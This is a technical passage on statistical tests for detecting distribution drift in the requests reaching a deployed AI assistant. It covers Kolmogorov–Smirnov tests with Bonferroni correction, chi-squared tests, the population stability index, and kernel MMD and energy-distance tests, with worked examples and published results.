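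For a deployed assistant, the obvious choice is the risk score that a safety classifier gives each request. Companies often run such a classifier already, so using its score takes almost no extra work. But the test then ignores every difference between requests with the same score. If nurses' questions about doses replace questions about recipes and both score 0.01, the test cannot detect the change. The assistant may make far more dangerous mistakes about doses, but the score doesn't reflect this because it measures the risk in the request, not the chance that the assistant will answer it badly.

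### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For one coordinate, let F_ref(t) be the share of reference inputs with a value of at most t, and F_win(t) the same share for the deployment window. The KS statistic is

D = max over t of |F_ref(t) − F_win(t)|.

With n reference inputs and m window inputs, the test raises an alarm at false-alarm rate α when D exceeds approximately

√(½ ln(2/α)) · √(1/n + 1/m).

At α = 0.05, the first factor is 1.358. This gives the thresholds quoted earlier for samples of 100 and 1,000, and 0.019 for two samples of 10,000. A larger reference sample lowers the threshold even when the window stays small. If a company compares 1,000 new requests with 100,000 stored ones instead of 1,000, the threshold falls from 0.061 to 0.043.

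The KS statistic depends only on the order of the values, so using the word count or its logarithm as the measure of length gives the same result. But it gives no extra weight to rare, extreme values, so it can miss a large change in how often they occur. Suppose a safety classifier gives a score above 0.9 to 0.1 percent of the reference requests and 0.5 percent of the new ones, and the other scores stay in the same proportions. High-risk requests are five times as common, but the KS gap is only 0.004, which is far too small to detect even with 10,000 inputs in each sample.

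### Correcting for many coordinates

Running a separate KS test on each of 32 independent coordinates at the 0.05 level would raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95³², or 81 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the overall level α by the number of coordinates K and raises an alarm if any p-value falls below α/K. The overall false-alarm rate is then at most K · α/K = α, regardless of how the coordinates depend on one another. When they are strongly correlated, the true rate is lower, and the test loses some power.

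The corrected thresholds at α = 0.05 are:

| Inputs in each sample | 1 coordinate | 32 coordinates | 768 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.267 | 0.321 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.085 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.032 |

Like the distances in the previous section, the KS gap is proportional to the contamination fraction ε. It is at most ε, and it equals ε only if the coordinate separates new inputs from old ones perfectly. At 1 percent contamination, the gap is at most 0.01, which is below every threshold in the table. At 5 percent, the gap can exceed the thresholds only with 10,000 inputs. At 20 percent, it can exceed them with 1,000 inputs, but with 100 it barely reaches the threshold for a single coordinate. When the true gap equals the threshold, the test still misses the drift in up to about half of all trials because of random variation.

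Setting the threshold equal to ε and solving for the sample size gives n = ln(2K/α) / ε². These are the smallest samples for which a perfectly separated drift reaches the threshold:

| Contamination fraction | 1 coordinate | 32 coordinates | 768 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37,000 | 72,000 | 103,000 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 2,900 | 4,100 |
| 20% | 92 | 179 | 258 |

With the correction, the required sample size grows slowly with K, because K appears only inside a logarithm. Testing 768 coordinates instead of one requires less than three times as much data, and drift can be detected in any of them. Poor separation between old and new requests increases the required sample size more. If the new requests follow the same bell curve as the old ones but one standard deviation higher, the gap is only 0.38ε, and the test needs about seven times as many samples as it would with complete separation.

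Running a separate permutation test on each of 768 coordinates takes more than 15,000 reshufflings per coordinate, because a p-value has to fall below 0.05/768, or about 0.000065. A better method is to shuffle whole inputs and use the largest KS gap over all coordinates as a single statistic. A thousand reshufflings are then enough, and the threshold accounts for correlations between coordinates.

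Since a large gap in any coordinate triggers an alarm, one unsuitable column can ruin the test. Pullu and colleagues planted artificial drift in a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol and ran KS tests on 11 columns. The test raised an alarm in every time window, with or without the planted drift. Two columns of identifiers, such as the number of a product collection's owner, had a gap of about 0.20 throughout. The column with the planted drift had a gap of about 0.06. By the formula above, a gap of about 0.021 was enough for an alarm, so the test might have worked without the identifiers, but Pullu and colleagues have not yet tried removing them. They suspect that their sampling also contributed, because they took the first rows of each block instead of random ones. In chat traffic, timestamps and session numbers would cause the same problem as the identifiers.

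### Counting categories

Some representations have no natural order, such as the language of a request, its topic or the class that a classifier predicts. For these, the operator can use Pearson's chi-squared test. It compares the observed count O in each category of each sample with the count E that would be expected if both samples had the same proportions:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

With C categories and no drift, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. The approximation becomes unreliable when expected counts are very small, and a common rule of thumb is that each cell should have an expected count of at least five.

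Dividing by E means that the same difference in counts adds more to the statistic when a category is rare. In the safety classifier example, each sample has 10,000 requests, of which 10 in the reference and 50 in the window score above 0.9. The expected count above 0.9 is 30 in each sample, and the statistic is 2 × 20²/30 + 2 × 20²/9,970, or about 26.7. The threshold is 3.84, and the p-value is about 2 in 10 million. The KS test missed this change. As with the simple counter described earlier, the operator has to choose the 0.9 cut-off before looking at the window.

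The population stability index (PSI) is a common alternative that began in credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble earlier ones. It sorts a variable into k bins, with reference shares q_j and new shares p_j, and computes

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) · ln(p_j / q_j).

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the conventional interpretation of the PSI, which comes from a text by Lewis. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. For example, if 20 percent of traffic comes from a new kind of request that falls entirely into one of ten equal bins, the PSI is 0.23, which is a small change by Lewis's cut-offs but a significant one by Metric Hub's.

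The main problem is that neither convention accounts for sample size. Yurdakul and Naranjo, whose work the review describes, showed that without drift, the PSI divided by 1/n + 1/m approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. They argued for thresholds based on that distribution. Without drift, with ten bins and 100 inputs in each sample, the PSI exceeds 0.1 about 83 percent of the time and 0.25 about 19 percent of the time. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, it exceeds 0.0034 only 5 percent of the time, so the conventional threshold of 0.1 is about thirty times the correct threshold for a test at the 0.05 level.

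One advantage of a fixed threshold is that trivial changes don't trigger alarms just because the sample is very large. But an important change can have a small PSI. The fivefold rise in high-risk requests gives a PSI of 0.006, which the convention describes as no substantial change. The index is also infinite if a bin is empty in one sample but not in the other, so a single request in a new language can push it past any threshold. Operators can avoid this by merging bins or adding a small constant to each count, but the result then depends on which they choose.

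### The "Failing Loudly" comparison

The study by Rabanser and colleagues, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019, is still the usual baseline for choosing a representation. Its main experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The team fitted each representation to training images, took a separate validation set as the reference, and altered the test images in ten ways:

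- Three strengths of random noise.
- Three strengths of rotation, displacement and zoom.
- Adversarial changes, which are small edits that make a classifier err.
- Removal of images from one class.
- Two combinations of image changes with changes in the class proportions.

Each alteration affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the relevant images. The team drew between 10 and 10,000 test images, repeated each experiment on five random splits, and tested at the 0.05 level. They used Bonferroni-corrected KS tests on each representation and also tried MMD on all coordinates jointly, with up to 1,000 images. These are the shares of runs with an alarm, averaged over all the alterations and both collections:

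| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier probabilities, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Trained autoencoder, KS | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Random projections, KS | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Principal components, KS | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Predicted class only, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
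| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

The best representation was the list of ten probabilities from an ordinary image classifier, which operators often have already. With 10,000 images, keeping only the predicted class reduced the detection rate from 79 to 57 percent, so the classifier's confidence contained much of the information about drift.

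Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the correction. The logarithm in the sample-size formula helps explain this result. Raw pixels, with 784 coordinates in MNIST and 3,072 in CIFAR-10, did no worse overall than 32 principal components. With 1,000 images, MMD was slightly better than KS on the untrained autoencoder (61 versus 56 percent) but much worse on the classifier probabilities (50 versus 70 percent).

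The averages hide large differences between alterations. With classifier probabilities and 10,000 images, KS tests always detected strong noise but detected the weakest noise in only 10 percent of runs. They detected the removal of a class in 40 percent of runs with 1,000 images and 70 percent with 10,000, even though Lipton and colleagues designed the method for this kind of label shift.

The size of each shift relative to the test's threshold explains these two detection rates. Each class makes up about a tenth of the images, so removing all, half or a tenth of one class shifts about 10, 5 or 1 percent of the distribution. With ten coordinates, the KS threshold is about 0.077 for two samples of 1,000 and 0.024 for two samples of 10,000. Only complete removal exceeds the first threshold, while complete and half removal exceed the second. The test should therefore detect drift in one-third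 of runs with the smaller samples and two-thirds with the larger ones, close to what the study found.

The team also tested whether MNIST's official training and test sets, which are supposed to be a random split, have the same distribution, and found that they do not. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on the pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. An operator can get a similar result when the reference sample and deployment window come from two slightly different logging systems.

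Peer reviewers of the study by Rabanser and colleagues noted that it covered only images, ignored dependence over time, and averaged its main results over two quite different collections. The conference accepted the paper, but its main reservation was that Rabanser and colleagues had not compared their methods with any outside two-sample tests.

Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the study in 2026 and came within a mean of 3 to 5 percentage points of the published rates for each method. They also reported MNIST and CIFAR-10 separately, which showed that the reviewers' concern about averaging was justified. With 1,000 images, all three of their tests detected every combined image and class change in MNIST but only about 60 percent of those in CIFAR-10. KS tests on raw pixels and on random projections never detected adversarial changes in CIFAR-10. In the original study, KS tests on classifier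 probabilities detected 83 percent of adversarial changes across both collections. Adversarial edits barely alter the pixels but are designed to alter the classifier's output, so the output is a natural place to look for them. The repeat did not include classifier probabilities, so it does not confirm the original study's main finding.

### From images to text

There is less evidence for text. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (Sodar and Sekseria, 2023) compared sets of 5,000 news articles with a reference set of 15,000 that contained no sports stories. When 10 percent of the new articles were about sports, Bonferroni-corrected KS tests on Doc2Vec, an early neural embedding, gave a mean p-value of 0.01 over five sets, and MMD gave 0.00. Reducing the embedding's dimensions with PCA raised these to 0.05 and 0.01, respectively.

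Sodar and Sekseria's results without drift are less reassuring. When neither the reference articles nor the new ones contained sports stories, the mean p-value should have been around 0.5 or higher. With Doc2Vec, it was 0.08 for KS and 0.07 for MMD. With a representation based on word frequencies, it was 0.05 and 0.00, so MMD raised false alarms consistently. The p-values were probably low because the representations were fitted to the same reference articles used in the test. A representation often describes the texts it was fitted to differently from new ones, and the test detects this difference. Fitting the representation to a third set of texts, as Rabanser and colleagues did with images, avoids the problem. So does using a ready-made embedding model.

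The choice of encoder seems to matter less. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) compared four encoders by changing the proportion of positive examples in samples of 5,000 texts. With MMD, all four performed about equally well, although the larger models and one designed for whole sentences tended to show the drift sooner.

More recently, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, compared several joint tests on telling human-written text from machine-written text and on detecting made-up answers from a large language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes for each token. Their new test, which counts how often a reference point's nearest neighbours are also reference points, was competitive with the kernel tests. They did not include coordinate-wise KS tests, so we can't tell from their results whether simple tests still perform comparably on such data. They also note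 that the hidden states of neighbouring tokens depend strongly on one another, which violates the assumption of independent inputs. For drift testing, it is therefore safer to compute one list of numbers per conversation than one per token.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports the closest test of black-box shift detection for AI safety. Leong ran KS tests on the scores of four safety classifiers, using 800 simulated streams and five types of shift. In 86.8 percent of the streams, the test raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The windows held only 100 or 200 scores.

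That is a high rate for such small windows, but most of the shifted prompts were harmful while the reference prompts were benign. Safety classifiers are built to separate these two groups, so their scores should change a great deal. Leong therefore describes the result as detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. The result gives little reason to expect an alarm when nurses start asking ordinary questions about doses. To detect that change, the operator needs a second representation that reflects the subject of a request, such as an embedding or a count of medical questions. If the operator tests both representations, the Bonferroni correction has to cover every coordinate in both.

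## Kernel tests: maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

Coordinate-wise tests examine each coordinate separately, so they can miss a change in how the coordinates depend on each other. Kernel tests compare whole inputs. A kernel k(x, y) scores how similar two inputs are, and the test checks whether inputs from the same sample resemble each other more than inputs from different samples do.

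### Average similarities within and between samples

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the representations of the two inputs. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how fast it falls. (Some software writes 2σ² in place of γ², so the same setting can mean different bandwidths in different packages.)

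The bounds on the misbehaviour rate used MMD in the form of a largest difference in averages over a class of functions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that its square has a much simpler form:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the distribution of the deployment window. With n reference inputs and m window inputs, the unbiased estimate is

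MMD²ᵤ = 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m−1)) · Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(nm) · Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums leave out the similarity of each input to itself, which is always 1 and would inflate the averages within samples.

Suppose the representation is the number of drugs a request mentions. Two reference requests mention 1 and 2 drugs, two window requests mention 3 and 5, and γ is 2. The kernel is then 0.779 for requests whose counts differ by 1, 0.368 for 2, 0.105 for 3 and 0.018 for 4.

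1. Within the reference sample, the only pair is (1, 2), with similarity 0.779.
2. Within the window, the only pair is (3, 5), with similarity 0.368.
3. Between the samples, the four pairs have similarities 0.368, 0.018, 0.779 and 0.105, which average 0.318.
4. The estimate is 0.779 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.318 = 0.51.

There are two other ways to split the four numbers into pairs. Putting 1 with 3 and 2 with 5 gives −0.50, and putting 1 with 5 and 2 with 3 gives −0.01. An unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative, and the values for all three splits add up to exactly zero. Four inputs are far too few for a test, but with larger samples the same kind of reshuffling gives the permutation threshold.

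Gretton and colleagues also describe a by-product that helps to interpret an alarm, the witness function

f(t) = average of k(xᵢ, t) − average of k(yⱼ, t).

The witness function is positive where reference inputs are denser and negative where window inputs are denser. In the example, it is 0.70 at one drug and −0.62 at five drugs. After an alarm, an operator can sort the window's requests by this value and read those with the lowest values.

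### When zero means equal distributions

MMD can be zero for two different distributions if the kernel is too simple. With the linear kernel, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, MMD is the distance between the two means. A polynomial kernel of degree two also accounts for variances, but Gretton and colleagues point out that it cannot separate distributions that share a mean and variance and differ only in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are.

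A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) lists the Gaussian, Matérn and inverse multiquadric kernels as characteristic. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖/γ), is also characteristic.

In the earlier example of children and sedatives, two words start to appear together without becoming more common. The means don't change, so a linear kernel gives an MMD of zero. A Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 gives an MMD² of about 0.013, so a test based on it will detect the change with enough data.

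The guarantee applies to the true distributions, but an estimate from a limited sample may be too noisy to distinguish from zero.

### Energy distance

Statisticians developed a similar measure in parallel, using distances instead of similarities. The energy distance is

2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

In the drug example, the average distance between samples is 2.5, and the distances within them are 1 and 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2.5 − 1 − 2 = 2.

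*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that energy distance is an MMD with a particular kernel. One version of that kernel is

k(x, y) = ‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖.

In the formula for MMD², the terms ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ cancel, leaving the energy distance. In the drug example, the average similarities are 2 and 6 within the samples and 3 between them, so MMD² is 2 + 6 − 2 × 3 = 2, as before. The same paper proves the converse, that every MMD is an energy distance for some measure of distance. If the average distances are finite, energy distance is zero only when the distributions are equal.

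Energy distance is convenient because it has no bandwidth to choose, but this also means an operator cannot tune it to finer differences. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, compared kernels on 800-dimensional data whose two distributions differed only in their correlations. At one common bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel had the most power, followed by the Laplace kernel and then energy distance. The ranking depends on the drift, though. *High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026) reports simulations in which both MMD and energy distance did poorly in one example, while energy distance came second among all the tests in another.

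### Bandwidth and the median heuristic

MMD² is near zero if γ is tiny, because every input resembles only itself and all the averages are near zero. It is also near zero if γ is huge, because every pair has a similarity near 1 and the averages cancel. In the drug example, MMD² is practically zero at γ = 0.1, 0.51 at γ = 2, and 0.001 at γ = 100.

As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set γ to the median distance between all pairs of inputs in the pooled sample. This rule, called the median heuristic, is the usual default, and *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) still describes it as a common choice. In the drug example, the six distances are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, so γ is 2. The pooled median does not depend on which sample each input came from, so reshuffling leaves it unchanged and the permutation test remains valid.

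*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2023) notes that the median heuristic works badly when drift occurs at a different scale from the typical distance. Suppose requests on the same topic are about 0.3 apart in an embedding and requests on different topics are 1.2 apart. If most pairs are on different topics, the heuristic sets the bandwidth to about 1.2, and two requests on the same topic have a similarity of 0.94, almost as if they were identical. The test can then detect a change in the mix of topics, but it has little power to detect a shift from questions about children's doses to questions about lethal ones. A bandwidth of 0.3 would lower the similarity within a topic to 0.37 and make such a shift easier to detect.

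### What the kernel measures in high dimension

With hundreds of coordinates, the median heuristic has another effect, which a Taylor expansion explains. Suppose that the representation has d roughly independent coordinates, each with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two inputs is a sum of d terms. It averages 2σ²d and varies around that by an amount of order √d. The median heuristic therefore gives γ² ≈ 2σ²d, and

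‖x − y‖² / γ² = 1 + u,

where u is only of order 1/√d. Nearly all pairs are about equally far apart, so the kernel operates on a very short stretch of its curve, where it is almost a straight line:

k(x, y) = e⁻¹ · (1 − u + u²/2 − …).

The constant term adds nothing to MMD², because 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. For the next term, let S_P and S_Q be the total variances of the two distributions, summed over coordinates, and let δ be the difference between their means. The average squared distance is 2S_P within the reference sample, 2S_Q within the window, and S_P + S_Q + ‖δ‖² between them. The term's contribution is

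[2(S_P + S_Q + ‖δ‖²) − 2S_P − 2S_Q] / (eγ²) = 2‖δ‖² / (eγ²).

The variances cancel, leaving only the difference in means. For bandwidths well above √d, the factor 1/e approaches 1, which gives the approximation 2‖δ‖²/γ² that Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues derive in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (2014).

Other differences enter through u²/2. If the means and total variances match, this term contributes 2‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖² / (eγ⁴), where ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices. This contribution has an extra factor of γ² in the denominator, and γ² grows with d.

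In 768 dimensions with σ = 1, shifting the mean of one coordinate by 0.5 adds about 0.00012 to MMD². Raising the correlation between two coordinates from 0 to 0.5 adds 1/768 as much. The kernel is still characteristic, but the test works almost like a comparison of means. The main exception is a change in overall spread. If the variance of every coordinate rises by 10 percent, MMD² increases by about 0.0009, because the small changes accumulate over the coordinates.

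### Power falls with dimension

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that unfair experiments led many people to believe that kernel tests work well in high dimensions. To study the effect of dimension, an experimenter must choose how the two distributions differ in each dimension, and that choice can make power rise, fall or stay level.

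"On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance Based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High ..." proposes holding the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions constant as the dimension grows. The KL divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probability densities, and it limits how well any test can tell them apart. For two normal distributions with variance σ² in every direction and means that differ by δ, it equals ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Suppose σ is 1 and the first mean is at the origin. Placing the second mean at (1, 0, …, 0) keeps the divergence at 0.5 in any dimension, while placing it at (1, 1, …, 1) raises the divergence from 0.5 in one dimension to 384 in 768, which makes the distributions far easier to tell apart.

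Reddi and colleagues ran three experiments on MMD with alternatives of the fair kind:

- Two normal distributions with different means, using a Gaussian kernel. Power fell as the dimension rose for every bandwidth from 1 to d, and the median heuristic gave the highest power.
- Two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, with different means, using a Laplace kernel. Power again fell for every bandwidth, but bandwidths of d or d² did better than the median heuristic.
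- Two normal distributions that differed only in the variance of one coordinate, using a Gaussian kernel. Power fell here too.

The heuristic's failure in the Laplace experiment seems to come from measuring distance differently than the kernel does. The kernel in their calculations adds up absolute differences between coordinates, a sum that grows with d, while the median Euclidean distance grows only with √d. In 768 dimensions, their formula makes MMD² about ten billion times smaller at a bandwidth of σ√d than at σd. Taking the median of the distances the kernel uses would avoid the problem.

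For a Gaussian kernel, Ramdas and colleagues derive the power of a cheaper estimate, the linear-time MMD, which uses each input only once. For a difference in means with Ψ = ‖δ‖/σ, the power at the 0.05 level is approximately

Φ( √n · Ψ² / √(8d + 8Ψ²) − 1.645 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula to a shift of one standard deviation in one coordinate, which keeps the KL divergence at 0.5. The column for the full estimate uses a similar normal approximation.

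| Dimension | Full MMD, 100 inputs per sample | Linear-time MMD, 100 inputs | Linear-time MMD, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99% | 28% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 10% | 30% |
| 768 | 36% | 6% | 11% |

Separate KS tests would do better on this drift. A shift of one standard deviation produces a KS gap of 0.38, while the Bonferroni threshold for 768 coordinates and 100 inputs per sample is 0.321, so the test would raise an alarm at least 80 percent of the time. But if the same shift were spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, each would move by only 0.036 standard deviations, and the KS tests would almost certainly miss it. MMD's power would still be 36 percent, because the Gaussian kernel depends only on distances, not on the direction of the shift. This may partly explain why neither method clearly beat the other in the image experiments of Rabanser and colleagues.

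These figures assume independent coordinates with equal variance. Embedding coordinates are usually correlated, so the effective dimension is lower than the number of coordinates and the loss is probably smaller. A large difference is also easy to detect in any dimension. Gretton and colleagues compared gene activity in normal and tumour tissue, with 12,600 measurements per sample and 25 samples of each kind. Their MMD test missed the difference in only 1 percent of trials.

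### Why earlier experiments showed no loss

In their original paper, Gretton and colleagues tested normal distributions in up to 2,500 dimensions and found that power fell only slowly as the dimension increased. Reddi and colleagues learned from them that the second distribution's mean was at (1, 1, …, 1), so the difference between the means grew with the dimension. In another paper, some of the same researchers placed that mean at (1, 0, …, 0), and power fell quickly. Neither paper explains why the mean was placed where it was.

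Part of the confusion came from equating the accuracy of the MMD estimate with the power of the test. The estimate's error shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension, but the test has to distinguish the estimate from zero. Against fair alternatives, the true MMD² falls at least as fast as 1/d as the dimension d grows, so the estimate can be accurate to three decimal places when the difference is in the fourth.

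### Sample size against dimension

Yan and Zhang worked out which differences MMD can detect when the sample size and the dimension d grow together. Their results cover Gaussian and Laplace kernels and energy distance, with a bandwidth of order √d. If the total sample size N grows more slowly than √d, the test detects only differences in means and total variance. If N grows faster than √d but more slowly than d^(3/2), the test detects differences in means and covariances but not in higher moments such as skewness. Detecting differences in each further pair of moments requires N to grow faster by another factor of d².

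For 768 dimensions, √d is about 28 and d^(3/2) is about 21,000. These are growth rates, not exact cut-offs, but they suggest that a few thousand requests may be too few to detect a change in the distribution's shape that leaves the means and covariances unchanged.

In one simulation, Yan and Zhang compared a normal and a Poisson distribution with the same mean and variance in 50 dimensions, where d^(3/2) is about 350. With sample sizes well below that, the test raised alarms about as often as it would if the distributions were identical. They also found that a smaller bandwidth increased the Gaussian kernel's power against differences in covariance but did not affect its power against a shift in the means.

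### Learning the kernel

One remedy is to learn the kernel from the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, pass each input through a neural network before applying the kernel, and train the network to maximise the test's power. In effect, the network learns a representation in which the two samples are further apart. Unlike a plain Gaussian kernel, the learned kernel can use a fine scale in one region of the data and a coarse scale in another. Liu and colleagues report better performance than earlier tests on benchmarks and real data.

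A network can find some difference between any two finite samples, so testing on its own training data would cause constant false alarms. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) describes the standard solution:

1. Split both samples into a training part and a test part.
2. Train the kernel on the training parts, maximising the estimated MMD² divided by its estimated standard deviation, a ratio that closely tracks power.
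3. Freeze the kernel and run an ordinary permutation test on the test parts.

Training the kernel on part of the data leaves less for the test. In the 768-dimensional example above, halving the samples from 100 inputs to 50 would reduce the power of a fixed Gaussian kernel from 36 percent to about 16 percent, so a learned kernel has to be much better than the fixed one just to match its power on the full samples. A kernel trained on too few inputs also overfits and may be worse than the default. The method therefore suits a company with thousands of requests per window better than one with a hundred.

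Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, learn the kernel's settings and run the test on the same data, then correct the threshold to account for the reuse. Their test had more power than data splitting at every split they tried. However, Chatterjee and Bhattacharya point out that the correction needs a normally distributed statistic, which restricts it to the linear-time MMD, an estimate with much less power.

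### Combining several kernels

Another remedy is to use several bandwidths at once, some for coarse differences and some for fine ones. A Bonferroni correction would be stricter than necessary, because statistics from neighbouring bandwidths are strongly correlated. MMDAgg, an aggregated test that Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe, gives each kernel its own threshold and raises an alarm if any kernel's statistic exceeds its threshold. The thresholds are adjusted together until the test's overall false alarm rate equals the chosen level.

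Setting thresholds jointly can increase power substantially. *Approximation Theorems for High-Dimensional Canonical U-Statistics* (2026) measured the gain for a similar test that takes the largest MMD over 20 coordinates instead of over bandwidths. With samples of 200 inputs, strongly correlated coordinates, and a shift of 0.15 standard deviations in one coordinate, power was 31.0 percent with joint thresholds and 18.8 percent with Bonferroni. Without correlation, the two methods had almost the same power.

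Chatterjee and Bhattacharya combine the kernels into one statistic. They compute MMD² for each of r kernels, collect the results in a vector v, estimate the covariance matrix Σ̂ of those results in the absence of drift, and use

T = vᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ v.

This is a Mahalanobis distance, which puts all the kernels on a common scale and gives less weight to agreement between kernels whose results are highly correlated. In their simulations with five bandwidths, from half to twice the median, it had more power than a Bonferroni correction. It also had more power than a single kernel with an optimised bandwidth, even when they gave that kernel twice as much data to make up for splitting. On handwritten digits, it did about as well as a single Gaussian kernel on clean images and better on noisy ones.

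With a handful of kernels, the test takes only a few times longer than an ordinary MMD test. Adding many more doesn't help, because power levels off and the inverse of Σ̂ becomes unstable. Combining bandwidths makes a bad choice of scale less likely, but they all apply to the same representation, so the test cannot discard coordinates that contain only noise, as a learned kernel can.

### Cheaper estimates

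The full MMD compares every pair of inputs. Two samples of 10,000 inputs have about 200 million pairs, and storing the full table of similarities takes 3.2 gigabytes at 64-bit precision. A permutation test can reuse the table but has to sum its entries again for each reshuffling.

The linear-time estimate of Gretton and colleagues takes two inputs from each sample at a time and computes

h = k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁).

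The linear-time estimate then averages h over all such groups of four. Each input appears only once, so the computer can discard it after use. The average has a nearly normal distribution, so the test needs no reshuffling. However, the linear-time estimate is noisier than the full one. Without drift, its standard deviation shrinks like 1/√n, compared with 1/n for the full estimate, so with 10,000 inputs in each sample it is 100 times as large. Because MMD² is proportional to the square of the contamination fraction, the smallest contamination the test can detect is about ten times as large as with the full estimate.

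A block estimate divides the samples into blocks of B inputs, computes the full MMD² within each block, and averages the results. It takes about n·B operations instead of n², but its noise is about √(n/B) times that of the full estimate.

Random Fourier features avoid pairs altogether. For any kernel that depends only on x − y, Reddi and colleagues show that

MMD² = ∫ s(w) · |Φ_P(w) − Φ_Q(w)|² dw,

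where Φ_P(w) is the average of e^{iw·x} over the distribution P, and s is a probability density that depends on the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, s is a normal distribution. The computer draws D random frequencies w from s, calculates the cosine and sine of w·x for every input, and compares their averages in the two samples. The work is proportional to n·D. But with a fixed set of frequencies, the kernel is no longer characteristic: two different distributions can agree at every frequency drawn, and the test then cannot detect the difference however much data it has.

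The Nyström approximation compares all inputs with a small set of ℓ landmarks drawn from the pooled data. Let Δ be the list of the witness function's values at the landmarks, and K the table of similarities among them. The approximation is

MMD² ≈ Δᵀ K⁻¹ Δ.

The landmark method computes about n·ℓ similarities and takes about ℓ³ operations to invert K. It is weak at detecting drift that affects few inputs. If 1 percent of the window is new and the two samples are equally large, 100 landmarks drawn at random from both samples combined will include no new input about 61 percent of the time. The test then has to detect the new inputs by their similarity to old ones.

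The table compares the methods for samples of 10,000 inputs each, using blocks of 100 inputs, 500 frequencies, and 100 landmarks. Values in the last column are relative to the full estimate.

| Estimate | Similarities or features to compute | Smallest detectable contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 200 million | 1 |
| Block | 2 million | about 3 times as large |
| Linear-time | 20,000 | about 10 times as large |
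| Random Fourier | 10 million | Depends on the frequencies |
| Nyström | 2 million | Depends on the landmarks |

Gretton and colleagues noted in 2012 that nobody knew how a low-rank approximation such as Nyström would affect the threshold. A permutation test solves this problem because it recomputes the same approximate statistic for every reshuffling. But the landmarks have to come from the pooled data or a separate set. If they all come from the reference sample, the two samples are no longer interchangeable and the false-alarm rate may be wrong.

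Gretton and colleagues recommend the full estimate for small samples and the linear-time estimate when data are plentiful but computing time is scarce. On three of their four datasets, the linear-time estimate needed much more data but far less computation to reach a given rate of missed differences. On the fourth, a set of recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, the two estimates needed about the same amount of computation.

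### Thresholds without reshuffling

Another way to save time is to compute the full estimate but skip the permutations. Gretton and colleagues derived thresholds from bounds on random error that hold for any distribution but are very cautious. On one set of neural recordings with 4,000 inputs per sample, the test missed the difference in 38 percent of trials with one of these thresholds and in every trial with another. It never missed the difference when the threshold came from resampling.

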